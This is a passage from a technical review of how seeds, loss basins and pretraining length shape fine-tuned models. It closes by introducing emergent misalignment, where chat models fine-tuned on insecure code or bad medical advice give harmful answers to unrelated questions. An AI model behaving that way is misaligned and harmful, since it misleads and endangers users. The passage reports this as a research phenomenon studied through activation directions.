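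Models that combine images and text show a similar sensitivity. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) describes pretraining several such versions of BERT ten times each, then fine-tuning each copy once to judge whether statements about images are true. It concludes that the models are sensitive to their initial weights and that nobody should claim a record from a single run. But because each copy was fine-tuned only once, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed.

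### Transplanting a representation

A variance split shows that pretraining runs differ in some way that matters later, but it doesn't identify the difference. Yang and Park believe the difference is in the representation, and they could test this in their artificial world by changing the representation directly.

Feeding the true coordinates of each city into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. When the coordinates were shuffled, so that each city had a fixed but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from a correct map, since giving each city its own signal did not help by itself.

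They then tried to move a representation that one model had learned into another, which they call representation distillation. The teacher was a super model and the recipient a bad one. In the first stage, the recipient continued pretraining on ordinary statements with an additional loss,

‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activation after the fifth of the six layers for a text x. This loss pulls the recipient's representation towards the teacher's. In the second stage, Yang and Park fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task and kept the additional loss switched on.

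As a control, they trained the same recipients to copy the teacher's output probabilities for the next piece of text. They also tried copying the representation first and then fine-tuning without the additional loss.

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying its outputs, with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
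| Copying its representation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copying its representation before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying outputs brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's but didn't help them generalize. Yang and Park compare this to subliminal learning, in which a teacher's outputs pass on its traits only to a student with the same base model. Copying the representation lifted both recipients above the threshold. It even raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32 in a model whose pretraining had never related the two groups of cities. Supplying the missing relations through later training on mixed statements failed in all 25 attempts.

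The fourth row complicates the claim that pretraining decides the outcome. Recipient A reached 0.20 during ordinary fine-tuning but fell back to 0.13, so a better starting representation was not enough. The recipients generalized only when the additional loss also held the representation in place. The experiment is good evidence that the representation matters, but it also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can undo a good one.

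Yang and Park also found that models that generalized well had changed their weights less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40). When they penalized changes to the fifth layer's activations, accuracy on familiar problems, which had been high for most models, ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and tracked out-of-distribution accuracy more closely. Their explanation is that a model with a poor representation can still fit the training problems by changing that representation, but this doesn't help with the mixed problems.

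The penalized scores also predicted which models made good teachers. Across 274 teachers and one recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's penalized score. In a shorter experiment with 29 teachers, the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the gains (correlation −0.21). A model's score after ordinary fine-tuning therefore reflects both the representation it starts with and how much of it survives.

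### Language models with ten pretraining seeds

Yang and Park checked the result in real language models using Pythia, a family of openly released models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had extended the family to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Yang and Park fine-tuned the models with 160 and 410 million weights on facts about 400 invented people. The fine-tuning text gave everyone's city and every city's country, but stated the person's country for only 240 people. In the out-of-distribution test, the models had to name the country of the other 160 people, which requires combining two facts. Across the ten pretraining seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger.

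At the smaller size, the worst model averaged 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Distilling a stronger model's representation into it at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 0.403. A control with no teacher, which held the model close to its own representation, reached only 0.256, so most of the gain came from the teacher. Distilling at layer 2 did no better than this control. At the larger size, distillation in the deep layers clearly beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. It failed when the additional loss was too strong. As before, copying outputs left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

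These experiments confirm the transfer, but they don't repeat the variance split. The range across the ten seeds comes from one fine-tuning run per model, so some of it may be fine-tuning noise.

Van der Wal and colleagues had studied the same models without fine-tuning and described pretraining as largely stable. The ten models at each size had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, except for two of the 50 runs, both 410-million-weight models whose loss had spiked during pretraining. Yang and Park's two weak models of that size may be the same two, but they report only the models' scores, not their seed numbers. If they are the same, the results at that size would partly show that distillation can repair a failed pretraining run. The 160-million-weight result avoids this problem, because van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers at that size.

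Models with similar accuracy also gave many different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, and found about 0.5 between models trained with different seeds. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, two such models choose the same option about 62% of the time. The models' representations developed in similar ways, as measured by how well simple classifiers could extract grammar and meaning from them. However, two models could do equally well on that measure while arranging the information differently.

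In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared how sentence vectors are arranged in the 25 BERT models from Sellam and colleagues. They trained a reversible network to convert one model's sentence vectors into another's, and found that shallow layers generally matched better than deep ones. This fits the Pythia result, where only deep layers had something useful to transfer, although the two experiments used different kinds of model.

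### What remains unexplained

Yang and Park acknowledge that their evidence is mostly synthetic and that they don't know whether the lottery exists in pretraining at a much larger scale. They tested only Transformers trained on text, so their results are not direct evidence about the image networks in which Neyshabur and colleagues found a shared basin. Distillation, their remedy, raised poor models only to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates.

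They also couldn't identify which property makes a representation good. Simple geometric summaries of the pretrained representation had almost no correlation with later generalization (at most 0.16 in either direction). A better predictor was how accurately a linear readout could recover the answer to the angle task from the model's activations before fine-tuning, but the 27 models that scored highest on it included only 7 of the 15 good and super models.

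## Whether sharing a basin means behaving alike

The evidence for convergence is mainly that fine-tuned models share a basin, while the evidence for divergence is mainly that they behave differently. A shared basin counts against divergence only if models in the same basin behave alike. Juneja and colleagues made a different inference when they took a barrier between two models as a sign that the models follow different rules. Even if a barrier always meant different behaviour, models without a barrier between them could still behave differently, so each inference needs its own evidence.

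### Planting a shortcut in the pictures

Testing whether a barrier indicates different behaviour is easier if we know which features each model uses. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) controlled this by adding artificial cues to image datasets. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures whose position depended on the label, so a network could classify a picture from the box alone. In CIFAR-100, the colour and position of the box together gave the label. In a third dataset, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing whose class always corresponded to the CIFAR-10 class. Networks tend to learn easy features first, so those trained on pictures with cues learned to rely on the cues.

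Lubana and colleagues then altered the test pictures by removing the cue, moving it at random, or replacing the picture and leaving the cue in place. A model is invariant to an alteration if the alteration doesn't raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same alterations. Two models that both ignore the cue can therefore be mechanistically similar even if they misread different pictures.

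The main test used two kinds of image network, trained on pictures with cues and fine-tuned on pictures without them. Accuracy was measured along the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, after matching the units. With a small or medium learning rate, there was no barrier on pictures with cues, and the fine-tuned model still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned model ignored the cue.

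When every pretraining image contained a cue, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. The pretrained model had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to learn a new rule during fine-tuning.

Another experiment, which used only 2,500 clean pictures for fine-tuning, shows how much of the shortcut can survive. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the cue, and guessing would score 10.

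| Pretraining pictures with a cue | Fine-tuning | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Picture replaced, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| 90% | small learning rate | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | medium learning rate | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
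| 90% | connectivity-based | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

The models in the first and third rows perform equally well on clean pictures. But when the box and the picture conflict, the first-row model still follows the box about 90% of the time, while the third-row model ignores it. The medium learning rate produced an intermediate result at 90% cues, so a model can rely partly on a cue, although the definition of mechanistic similarity treats reliance as all or nothing. Lubana and colleagues left the large learning rate out of this comparison because it often gave poor accuracy on clean pictures.

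Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the paper's own method, deliberately creates a barrier between the new and pretrained weights. One added loss term raises the loss at points between them, up to a fixed limit. Another brings the network's average features for pictures with and without the cue closer together within each class.

The method works well, but not always because of the barrier. On CIFAR-100 with 60% cues, the barrier term was essential. Without it, the model followed the cue on 81.6% of the replaced pictures, compared with 14.6% when both terms were used. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the feature term, which cut that figure from 83.4% to 24.4% without the barrier term. On the clothing dataset, using only the barrier term produced a model that scored 74.2% without a cue and 40.4% with the correct one. That model had learned to answer against the cue, so a barrier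 can accompany a change of rule without indicating what the new rule is.

### Why curved paths still join different models

Lubana and colleagues also trained one ResNet-18 with cues and another without, and looked for a curved path between them:

path(t) = (1 − t)²·w1 + 2t(1 − t)·w3 + t²·w2

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and w3 is a third set of weights that bends the path. They trained w3 to keep the loss low along the whole path. Such paths were easy to find, while the straight line had a barrier even after they reordered the units. But accuracy along the paths stayed high only on the kind of picture used to find them, and fell when the cues changed.

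Mode connectivity of this kind depends only on the loss on one dataset, so it can join models with different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues cite a theorem that all zero-loss solutions form one connected set if every layer has at least one more unit than it needs to fit the data and the activation function meets certain technical assumptions. The proof does not depend on which features produce the zero loss, so it applies to both a model that reads the box and a model that recognizes the object.

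### How far to trust a barrier

Lubana and colleagues say in their abstract that they demonstrate that two models use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected. In the paper, this is a conjecture, which they prove only for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. The conjecture applies only if the models cannot be linearly connected even after their units are reordered.

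The conjecture is hard to refute, because nobody can test every alteration of the input. If two models had a barrier but responded alike to every alteration tested, one could still attribute the barrier to an untested one. For example, when matching the units of two ordinary ResNets fails to remove the barrier between them, the models may have learned different mechanisms, or the search may have missed a suitable ordering of the units.

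The experiments also compare a model before and after fine-tuning on different data, whereas two fine-tuning seeds share their data and settings. The BERT clusters are closer to the two-seed case. Models separated by a barrier differed greatly on HANS but hardly at all on the unfamiliar test for duplicate questions. A barrier between two seeds is a good reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but the difference may be small or hard to find.

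### Different answers without a barrier

The absence of a barrier between two models is much weaker evidence that they behave alike, and a model with two weights shows why. Suppose the correct answer is always +1 or −1, and the model receives two clues, each of which equals the correct answer 90% of the time. The clues are never wrong together, so they agree on 80% of inputs and conflict on the other 20%. Model A, with weights (1, 0), outputs the first clue, and Model B, with weights (0, 1), outputs the second.

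Each model is right 90% of the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared loss is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The model halfway between them, with weights (0.5, 0.5), gives the correct answer when the clues agree and 0 when they conflict, so its loss is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. The loss is lower between A and B than at either model, so there is no barrier, yet the two models disagree on 20% of inputs.

The midpoint has a lower loss because the two models disagree. The formula given earlier for models that are linear in their weights gives the reduction as a quarter of the average squared difference between the two outputs, or 0.25 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.2. Model soups also improve only when their members differ.

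The gap can widen on unfamiliar inputs. If the second clue becomes random, A is still right 90% of the time, but B is right only 50% of the time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their claims allow such cases, since any two exact solutions of a linear system can be mixed regardless of which features they use. In a simplified setting, they find that a straight line can connect two mechanisms only if they are similarly complex.

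The absence of a barrier constrains a network somewhat. For their one-hidden-layer network, Lubana and colleagues prove that if two models fit the training data exactly and have no barrier between them, the same units must be active in both for every training example. A ReLU unit's output bends upwards wherever the unit switches on or off along the line between the two models. The network adds up its units' outputs, so upward bends can't cancel, and the total stays constant only if no unit switches. However, the proof covers only the training examples, so different units could be active in the two models on other inputs.

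Two models can give identical answers and have no barrier between them, yet have different representations. For example, a linear network could receive two inputs, x1 and x2, and output the activation of its first hidden unit. If the hidden activations are (x1, 0) in one version and (x1, 10·x2) in another, both versions and every mixture of their weights output x1. But if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the two versions' hidden activations is only about 0.01.

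*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this kind of difference in deep linear networks. Some solutions process only the input directions that matter for the task, and others process irrelevant ones as well. A linear regression can't predict the second type's activations from the first's. How well one network's activations predict another's therefore depends mainly on the type of solution, and is weak evidence of whether the networks compute the same function. These networks are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

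### Five models from one starting point

Real fine-tuned models in one basin also disagree. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) took ResNet-50 networks from five independent pretraining runs on ImageNet and fine-tuned each five times on other image datasets. This let them compare ensembles of five models from the same pretrained network with ensembles of five from different ones. They found no significant drop in accuracy along the line between the weights of two models from the same pretrained network.

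Diversity here is the share of test images on which two models disagree, divided by the higher of their error rates. On CIFAR-100, with networks pretrained without labels, it was 66% for two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Each model was wrong on about 14% of the images, so the two disagreed on about 9%. Models from different pretrained networks disagreed on about 11%, so most of the disagreement was already present within one basin.

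This disagreement is useful when the models are combined in an ensemble. A single model scored 85.96% on average, while an ensemble of five models fine-tuned from one pretrained network scored 87.33%, and an ensemble of five from different pretrained networks scored 88.10%. Staying within one basin therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement over a single model that using different networks gave. With networks pretrained on labelled images, it gave half.

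Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network disagreed on roughly a quarter of the images when the images were artificially corrupted. But accuracy fell to about 58%, and the models disagreed slightly less relative to their number of errors than they did on clean images. The extra errors therefore account for the extra disagreement.

To see whether leaving the basin would help, Sadrtdinov and colleagues used snapshot ensembling. They started with a fine-tuned model, raised the learning rate, lowered it again, saved the result and repeated the cycle from there. Higher learning rates and longer cycles move the weights further. They also tried a version called StarSSE, in which every new model starts from the first fine-tuned one. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 with networks pretrained without labels.

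| Five models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Disagreement relative to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs from one pretrained network | 85.96% | 87.33% | 66% |
| Snapshots, moderate cycles, no barrier | 85.27% | 87.11% | 72% |
| StarSSE, moderate cycles, no barrier | 85.79% | 87.63% | 72% |
| Snapshots, strong cycles, with a barrier | 82.52% | 85.60% | 81% |
| Runs from different pretrained networks | 85.96% | 88.10% | 80% |

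The snapshots that left the basin were about as diverse as models from different pretrained networks, but so much less accurate that an ensemble of five scored below one ordinary fine-tuned model. Their accuracy on the training images didn't fall, so they had overfitted the new task and lost some of the benefit of pretraining. A penalty for moving away from the first fine-tuned model brought the snapshots' average accuracy back up to 85.65% and the ensemble's to 87.26%.

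Models fine-tuned from other pretrained networks lie outside the basin and are just as accurate, so being outside it isn't harmful in itself. Accuracy seems to drop when a model moves too far from its pretrained weights without new pretraining. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether a better method could move a model out of the basin without losing accuracy.

The figures fit a gradual relation between basins and behaviour better than a sharp one. Models separated by a barrier disagreed more, but the moderate cycles also increased disagreement without creating a barrier. Snapshot diversity also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 10 points.

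### How much diversity one basin can hold

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) asked whether an ensemble restricted to one basin could match one drawn from several. They trained their networks from scratch because a shared pretrained start would have affected the results. To keep five networks in one basin, they relied on the finding of Frankle and colleagues that copies of a network made after a certain point in training stay connected.

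Their test for a shared basin was stricter than comparing pairs. They mixed all five networks in random proportions and compared each mixture's accuracy with the weighted average accuracy of its members. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, mixtures of networks from one basin were slightly better than that average, while mixtures of independently trained networks were 68 points worse.

Lion and colleagues then tried to bring in knowledge from other basins by training each network in the shared basin to copy the output probabilities of a network trained in another basin. The five networks still had no barrier between them. As a control, they applied the same copying to independently trained networks. The table below shows the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, with the gain from averaging calculated from the other two columns.

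| Five networks | Average accuracy of one | Accuracy of the ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| One basin, with copying | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |
| Independent, with copying | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |

Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough functional diversity, in principle, to nearly match an ensemble drawn from several basins. The last column supports a more modest conclusion, that one basin can hold an ensemble that is almost as accurate. It doesn't show that the members are almost as diverse, because copying made each network more accurate without increasing the gain from averaging. The match was also less close for vision transformers, where the ensemble with copying scored 58.70% on CIFAR-100 and the independent one scored 59.88%.

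Networks in one basin can behave differently. The five networks in the second row passed a demanding test for a shared basin but still differed enough for averaging to add more than two points.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent test, compares networks' answers directly. It considers groups of networks in which every mixture of the members also performs well, and counts the correct answers that networks share within a group and between groups. The two counts were not close, so group membership carries some information about behaviour. The paper nevertheless concludes that the ability to mix networks is "only loosely related to functional similarity".

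One reason the relation is loose may be that the absence of a loss barrier between two models partly reflects their training history. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths usually depend on shared early training or matched units. In either case, the two models' weights correspond, and they can still correspond after the models learn to answer some inputs differently. Fine-tuned models share all of pretraining, so we should expect few barriers between them even if they disagree.

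A barrier between two fine-tuned models is therefore moderate evidence that they behave differently on some inputs, provided that reordering the units doesn't remove it. The absence of a barrier is weak evidence that they behave alike, particularly on unfamiliar inputs, since most of the spread in BERT's HANS scores lay within the larger cluster. The shared basins that Neyshabur and colleagues found are compatible with the divergent behaviour that McCoy, Min and Linzen found, so the only way to establish whether two copies agree is to compare their answers.

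## Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more reproducible

RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT, and its fine-tuned copies formed no clear clusters. One hypothesis is that the longer pretraining explains this difference from BERT. If pretraining continues until the loss stops falling, separate fine-tuning runs should reach roughly the same solution, which would make fine-tuning path-independent. If pretraining stops earlier, chance details such as data order should lead them to different solutions. Large language models usually see most of their text only once, and their loss is still falling when pretraining ends. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuned copies of such a model should rely on different rules and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

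### The argument from BERT, RoBERTa and T5

Longer pretraining could make fine-tuning more reproducible in two ways. A pretrained network has many features that could help with a new task, and many combinations of them fit the fine-tuning data equally well. After longer pretraining, one combination may stand out as the most predictive, so every run would use it. Longer pretraining may also put the weights deeper in a loss basin, so that fine-tuning on a related task would be less likely to move them out of it.

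The main evidence is that fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and T5, which both had more pretraining than BERT, seem to be better connected than fine-tuned copies of BERT. Gueta and colleagues found that mixtures of fine-tuned RoBERTa models performed well, and Qin and colleagues found the same for T5.

A second argument comes from reward models, which developers fine-tune from a language model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. OpenAI researchers who trained a model to write summaries from human feedback used 3 to 10 seeds for the reward model and kept the best one, which improved performance. Their language model had made only one to three passes through its data. But picking the best of several runs helps whenever scores vary, even if every run lies in one basin. The improvement also doesn't show that longer pretraining would have reduced the variation.

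Comparing models with the same pretraining loss would test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, fine-tuning should be more reproducible for a small model trained on more data than for a large model trained on less.

The earlier post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger) separates several properties that the hypothesis combines. Final models may vary across seeds, either continuously or in distinct clusters, and a run may settle into its cluster early or switch late in training. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together, but they have no proof and describe themselves as "mostly agnostic" about how path-dependent training is. They expect the answer to vary with the task and the architecture. A reader commented that path independence is much harder to establish than path dependence, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent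 on practically all inputs.

### Missing clusters are not missing barriers

Juneja and colleagues report that fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa formed no clear clusters but still varied, with barriers between them on a similar scale to those between BERT models.

Clustering depends on the pattern of barriers as well as their size. Suppose six models form two groups of three, with a convexity gap of 0.01 between models in the same group and 0.10 between models in different groups. A clustering method will find the two groups. If every pair instead has a gap of 0.10, there are no groups, but the models are less well connected, because the larger gap now separates all 15 pairs rather than only 9 of them.

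The RoBERTa result therefore doesn't show that the copies share a basin, which the hypothesis requires. The mixtures that Gueta and colleagues tested are better evidence, though those tests could also miss barriers between particular pairs.

RoBERTa did better than BERT on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may indicate that a model would benefit from more pretraining. But RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differ slightly from BERT's, so the length of pretraining may not be the cause. T5 differs even more, since it answers by generating text and needs no new output layer.

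The length of pretraining cannot be the only factor. Among BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, the smaller cluster contained 12 of the 100 on MNLI but only one of the 48 on CoLA. The task probably explains part of this difference. The output layer may also explain some of it, because Juneja and colleagues note that their CoLA runs seem to have shared an initial output layer and differed only in data order.

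### Fine-tuning from successive checkpoints

Fine-tuning several checkpoints from one pretraining run shows the effect of longer pretraining more clearly, because the architecture and training method stay the same. Qin and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model, fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on MNLI with different initial values, and tested mixtures of the two copies' weights. The later the checkpoint, the better the mixtures performed. With full fine-tuning, the mixtures showed no drop in performance relative to the copies at any checkpoint tested beyond 6,250 steps.

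This supports the idea that pretraining improves connectivity, but the improvement came very early. Each step used 2,048 text sequences, so 6,250 steps used 12.8 million. BERT's pretraining used twenty times as many, 256 million, over a million steps of 256 sequences each. If connectivity depended only on the amount of pretraining, BERT should have passed this point long before its pretraining ended, yet some of its fine-tuned copies have barriers between them.

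Either another difference between the two models matters, or Qin and colleagues' experiment missed some barriers. The second is quite possible, because three repetitions would miss a cluster like BERT's about half the time.

They also fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on MNLI and another on SST-2, which involves classifying the opinion in a text as positive or negative. Each copy did little better than guessing on the other's task. As pretraining went on, however, a wider range of mixtures did well on both tasks, and by 60,000 steps no mixture did poorly on both. Longer pretraining therefore seems to bring the good regions for different tasks closer together. This is consistent with a shared basin, but doesn't show that models fine-tuned on one task with different seeds learn the same rule.

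### Perturbing one of two identical runs

In their instability analysis, Frankle and colleagues give the two copies different data orders, so the analysis can show only whether a network withstands ordinary training noise. Altıntaş and colleagues developed a finer test, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, that removes this noise. They gave both copies the same batches and the same changes to the images, and made the hardware's calculations repeatable. Without further intervention, the two copies end up identical.

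They then changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen step:

θ′ = θ + σ·ε

Here θ is the list of weights at that step, ε is a random direction, and σ is the size of the change. The researchers scaled ε so that σ = 1 is a change about as large as the network's weights at initialization, and σ = 0.01 is about 1% of that. Both copies finished training in the same way, and the researchers measured the barrier between them on the training data.

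In most experiments, ε followed the gradient of one extra batch, so the change resembled an additional training step. Other experiments used directions spread more evenly over all the weights. Varying σ made it possible to measure how large a change a network withstands, even when ordinary noise has no visible effect.

A single change should normally cause less divergence than training with two different data orders, which introduces a new difference at every step. Altıntaş and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-20, a small image network, using a change matched in size to the noise of one training step. A much larger change can cause more divergence than different seeds would.

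At the start of training on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight in ResNet-20 was enough to produce a barrier, even when the change was much smaller than the rounding differences that graphics hardware causes. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only a change of about 10% still had an effect. The matching method reordered some units in ResNet-20 but failed to remove these barriers. In the fine-tuned transformers, including BERT, it found no better order than the existing one.

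### Image networks with more pretraining

To see how pretraining changes this sensitivity, Altıntaş and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 75,000 steps and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000. When fine-tuning began from a checkpoint only 180 steps into pretraining, perturbations caused barriers similar to those in training from scratch, but fine-tuning from later checkpoints was far more stable. The table shows the results of perturbing one copy's weights at the first step of fine-tuning.

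| Size of the change (σ) | Distance between copies, after 30% of pretraining | Distance between copies, after all of pretraining | Barrier in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 40.8 | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Even the smallest change led the two copies to different weights, and a change a thousand times larger hardly moved them farther apart. Pretraining kept both copies in a region without barriers, but their final weights still depended on the path fine-tuning took. Since 30% of pretraining worked as well as all of it, continuing until the loss stopped falling seems to have been unnecessary.

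When they instead pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, barriers from the later checkpoints were again close to zero for changes of up to 1%. For larger changes, fine-tuning was less stable than from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, so stability depends partly on the pair of tasks.

Altıntaş and colleagues had no intermediate checkpoints for vision transformers, so they compared finished models after fine-tuning them on CIFAR-100. Two of the models had the same size and the same initial pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. One had then trained further on ordinary ImageNet, and its barriers were about ten times as high as the other's. They interpret this as an effect of longer pretraining, but the additional training also changed the data and the task, so length may not be the cause.

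### Language models with more pretraining

Longer pretraining did not consistently make language models more stable. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned Sellam and colleagues' BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The last checkpoint gave the highest barriers on two of five tasks, RTE (the small inference dataset) and QNLI (which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The barriers on QNLI reached several units of loss, while those on CoLA stayed below about 0.01 at every checkpoint. The low barriers on CoLA fit what Juneja and colleagues found.

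On QNLI and MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, pairs of models with higher barriers also had less similar representations near the output.

Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the last checkpoint had overfitted its pretraining data, which it had seen about 100 times, and had become brittle as a result. In support, they point out that it had the lowest accuracy on QNLI and RTE. But those scores come from before fine-tuning, when a classifier's new output layer still has random weights. The last checkpoint's loss was 0.70 on both tasks, and guessing between two answers gives ln 2, or about 0.69, so its accuracy at that stage has little meaning. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate on all five tasks:

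| Pretraining steps | QNLI | RTE | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 84% | 64% | 72% | 77% | 88% |
| 200,000 | 89% | 64% | 77% | 83% | 91% |
| 2,000,000 | 91% | 66% | 84% | 85% | 92% |

On QNLI, more pretraining made the fine-tuned models better but less stable. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that too little pretraining causes BERT's divergence. The last checkpoint had twice as many pretraining steps as the original BERT.

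Each figure averages only two runs, and a different pretraining seed might rank the checkpoints differently. BERT fine-tuning also takes very small steps, so some of the perturbations may have been larger than the differences that two ordinary seeds create. The experiment shows that the last checkpoint is more fragile on some tasks, but it doesn't measure how often two seeds would end in separate basins.

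The same trend appeared in OLMo-1B, a decoder-only model with about a billion weights. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints tended to have higher barriers between them. By the end of pretraining, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, so it is the kind of small, heavily trained model that should be reproducible if the hypothesis is correct.

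Part of the increase in barriers could come from measuring them in units of loss. A model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens probably predicts poorly even after fine-tuning, so its loss has less room to rise when averaging damages it. This matters less for the two later checkpoints. The trend also may not hold for much larger models, which withstand more random noise in their weights.

The hypothesis is therefore only partly right. Some pretraining makes fine-tuned copies much easier to connect, and most of this benefit can come well before the pretraining loss stops falling. Further pretraining can leave stability unchanged or reduce it, depending on the model and the task. Even when pretraining removes the loss barriers between copies, they may still behave differently.

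### Better models or more similar models

Altıntaş and colleagues connect their BERT result to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which reports that longer pretraining can make language models perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They found it after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and after fine-tuning that teaches it to work with images.

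Their explanation is "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer a model is pretrained, the more easily later changes to its weights damage it. They also analyse a simplified linear model that learns its features one after another during pretraining. As pretraining continues, this linear model becomes more sensitive, and its performance after fine-tuning must eventually fall.

This finding concerns quality, which can change independently of reproducibility. If three copies fine-tuned from an early checkpoint score 78%, 80% and 82%, while three from a late checkpoint all score 75%, longer pretraining has made the copies worse but their scores more consistent. The BERT models on QNLI showed the opposite pattern, becoming more accurate but less stable.

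Greater sensitivity could still reduce reproducibility, because different seeds produce different weights, and the same difference in weights has a larger effect on a more sensitive network's answers. But sensitivity alone doesn't create a barrier. If the loss along the line between two models is k·x², with the models at x = −1 and x = 1, both have a loss of k and the midpoint has a loss of zero. Raising k from 1 to 10 makes the loss far more sensitive to x without creating a barrier. A barrier requires the loss to bend downwards somewhere along the line, as it does at the top of a hill.

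More pretraining can also make fine-tuning more robust. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates how wrong labels in the fine-tuning data affect the final error of a simplified model. It defines the excess error as

Δe(α, ε) = e(α, ε) − e(α, 0)

where α measures the amount of pretraining data, ε measures the label noise, and e is the error that remains after unlimited fine-tuning. For a fixed amount of label noise, more pretraining data reduces this excess. It also lowers the error when all the labels are correct.

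This doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues, because the two analyses use different models and consider different kinds of disturbance. It also doesn't show that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more reproducible. Two runs that differ only in their seed train on the same wrong labels, so a model could be robust to those errors and still depend on the order of the training examples.

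## Whether fine-tuned copies of one model change in the same internal directions

Loss barriers and test scores show where fine-tuned copies end up in weight space and how they answer, but little about what fine-tuning changed inside them. The feature comparison by Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning had changed two image models partly in the same way, and recent work has looked for such shared changes in language models.

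This work mostly compares models fine-tuned from one starting model on different data. Whether models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds change alike is a separate question. If different datasets led to the same internal change, we would expect different seeds to do so too, because those runs differ only by chance. But this inference is only as strong as the evidence that different datasets lead to the same change.

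### A direction for bad behaviour

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Several datasets have this effect, so researchers can compare what each one changes in the model. These experiments start from chat models already trained to follow instructions rather than from pretrained models.

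A layer's activations for a piece of text form a list of often several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in this space that goes with some property of the text. To find one for misalignment, researchers average the activations over harmful answers and over harmless ones, and subtract:

v = (mean activation on harmful answers) − (mean activation on harmless answers)

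The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.01, so even a moderate cosine is far from what chance would produce.

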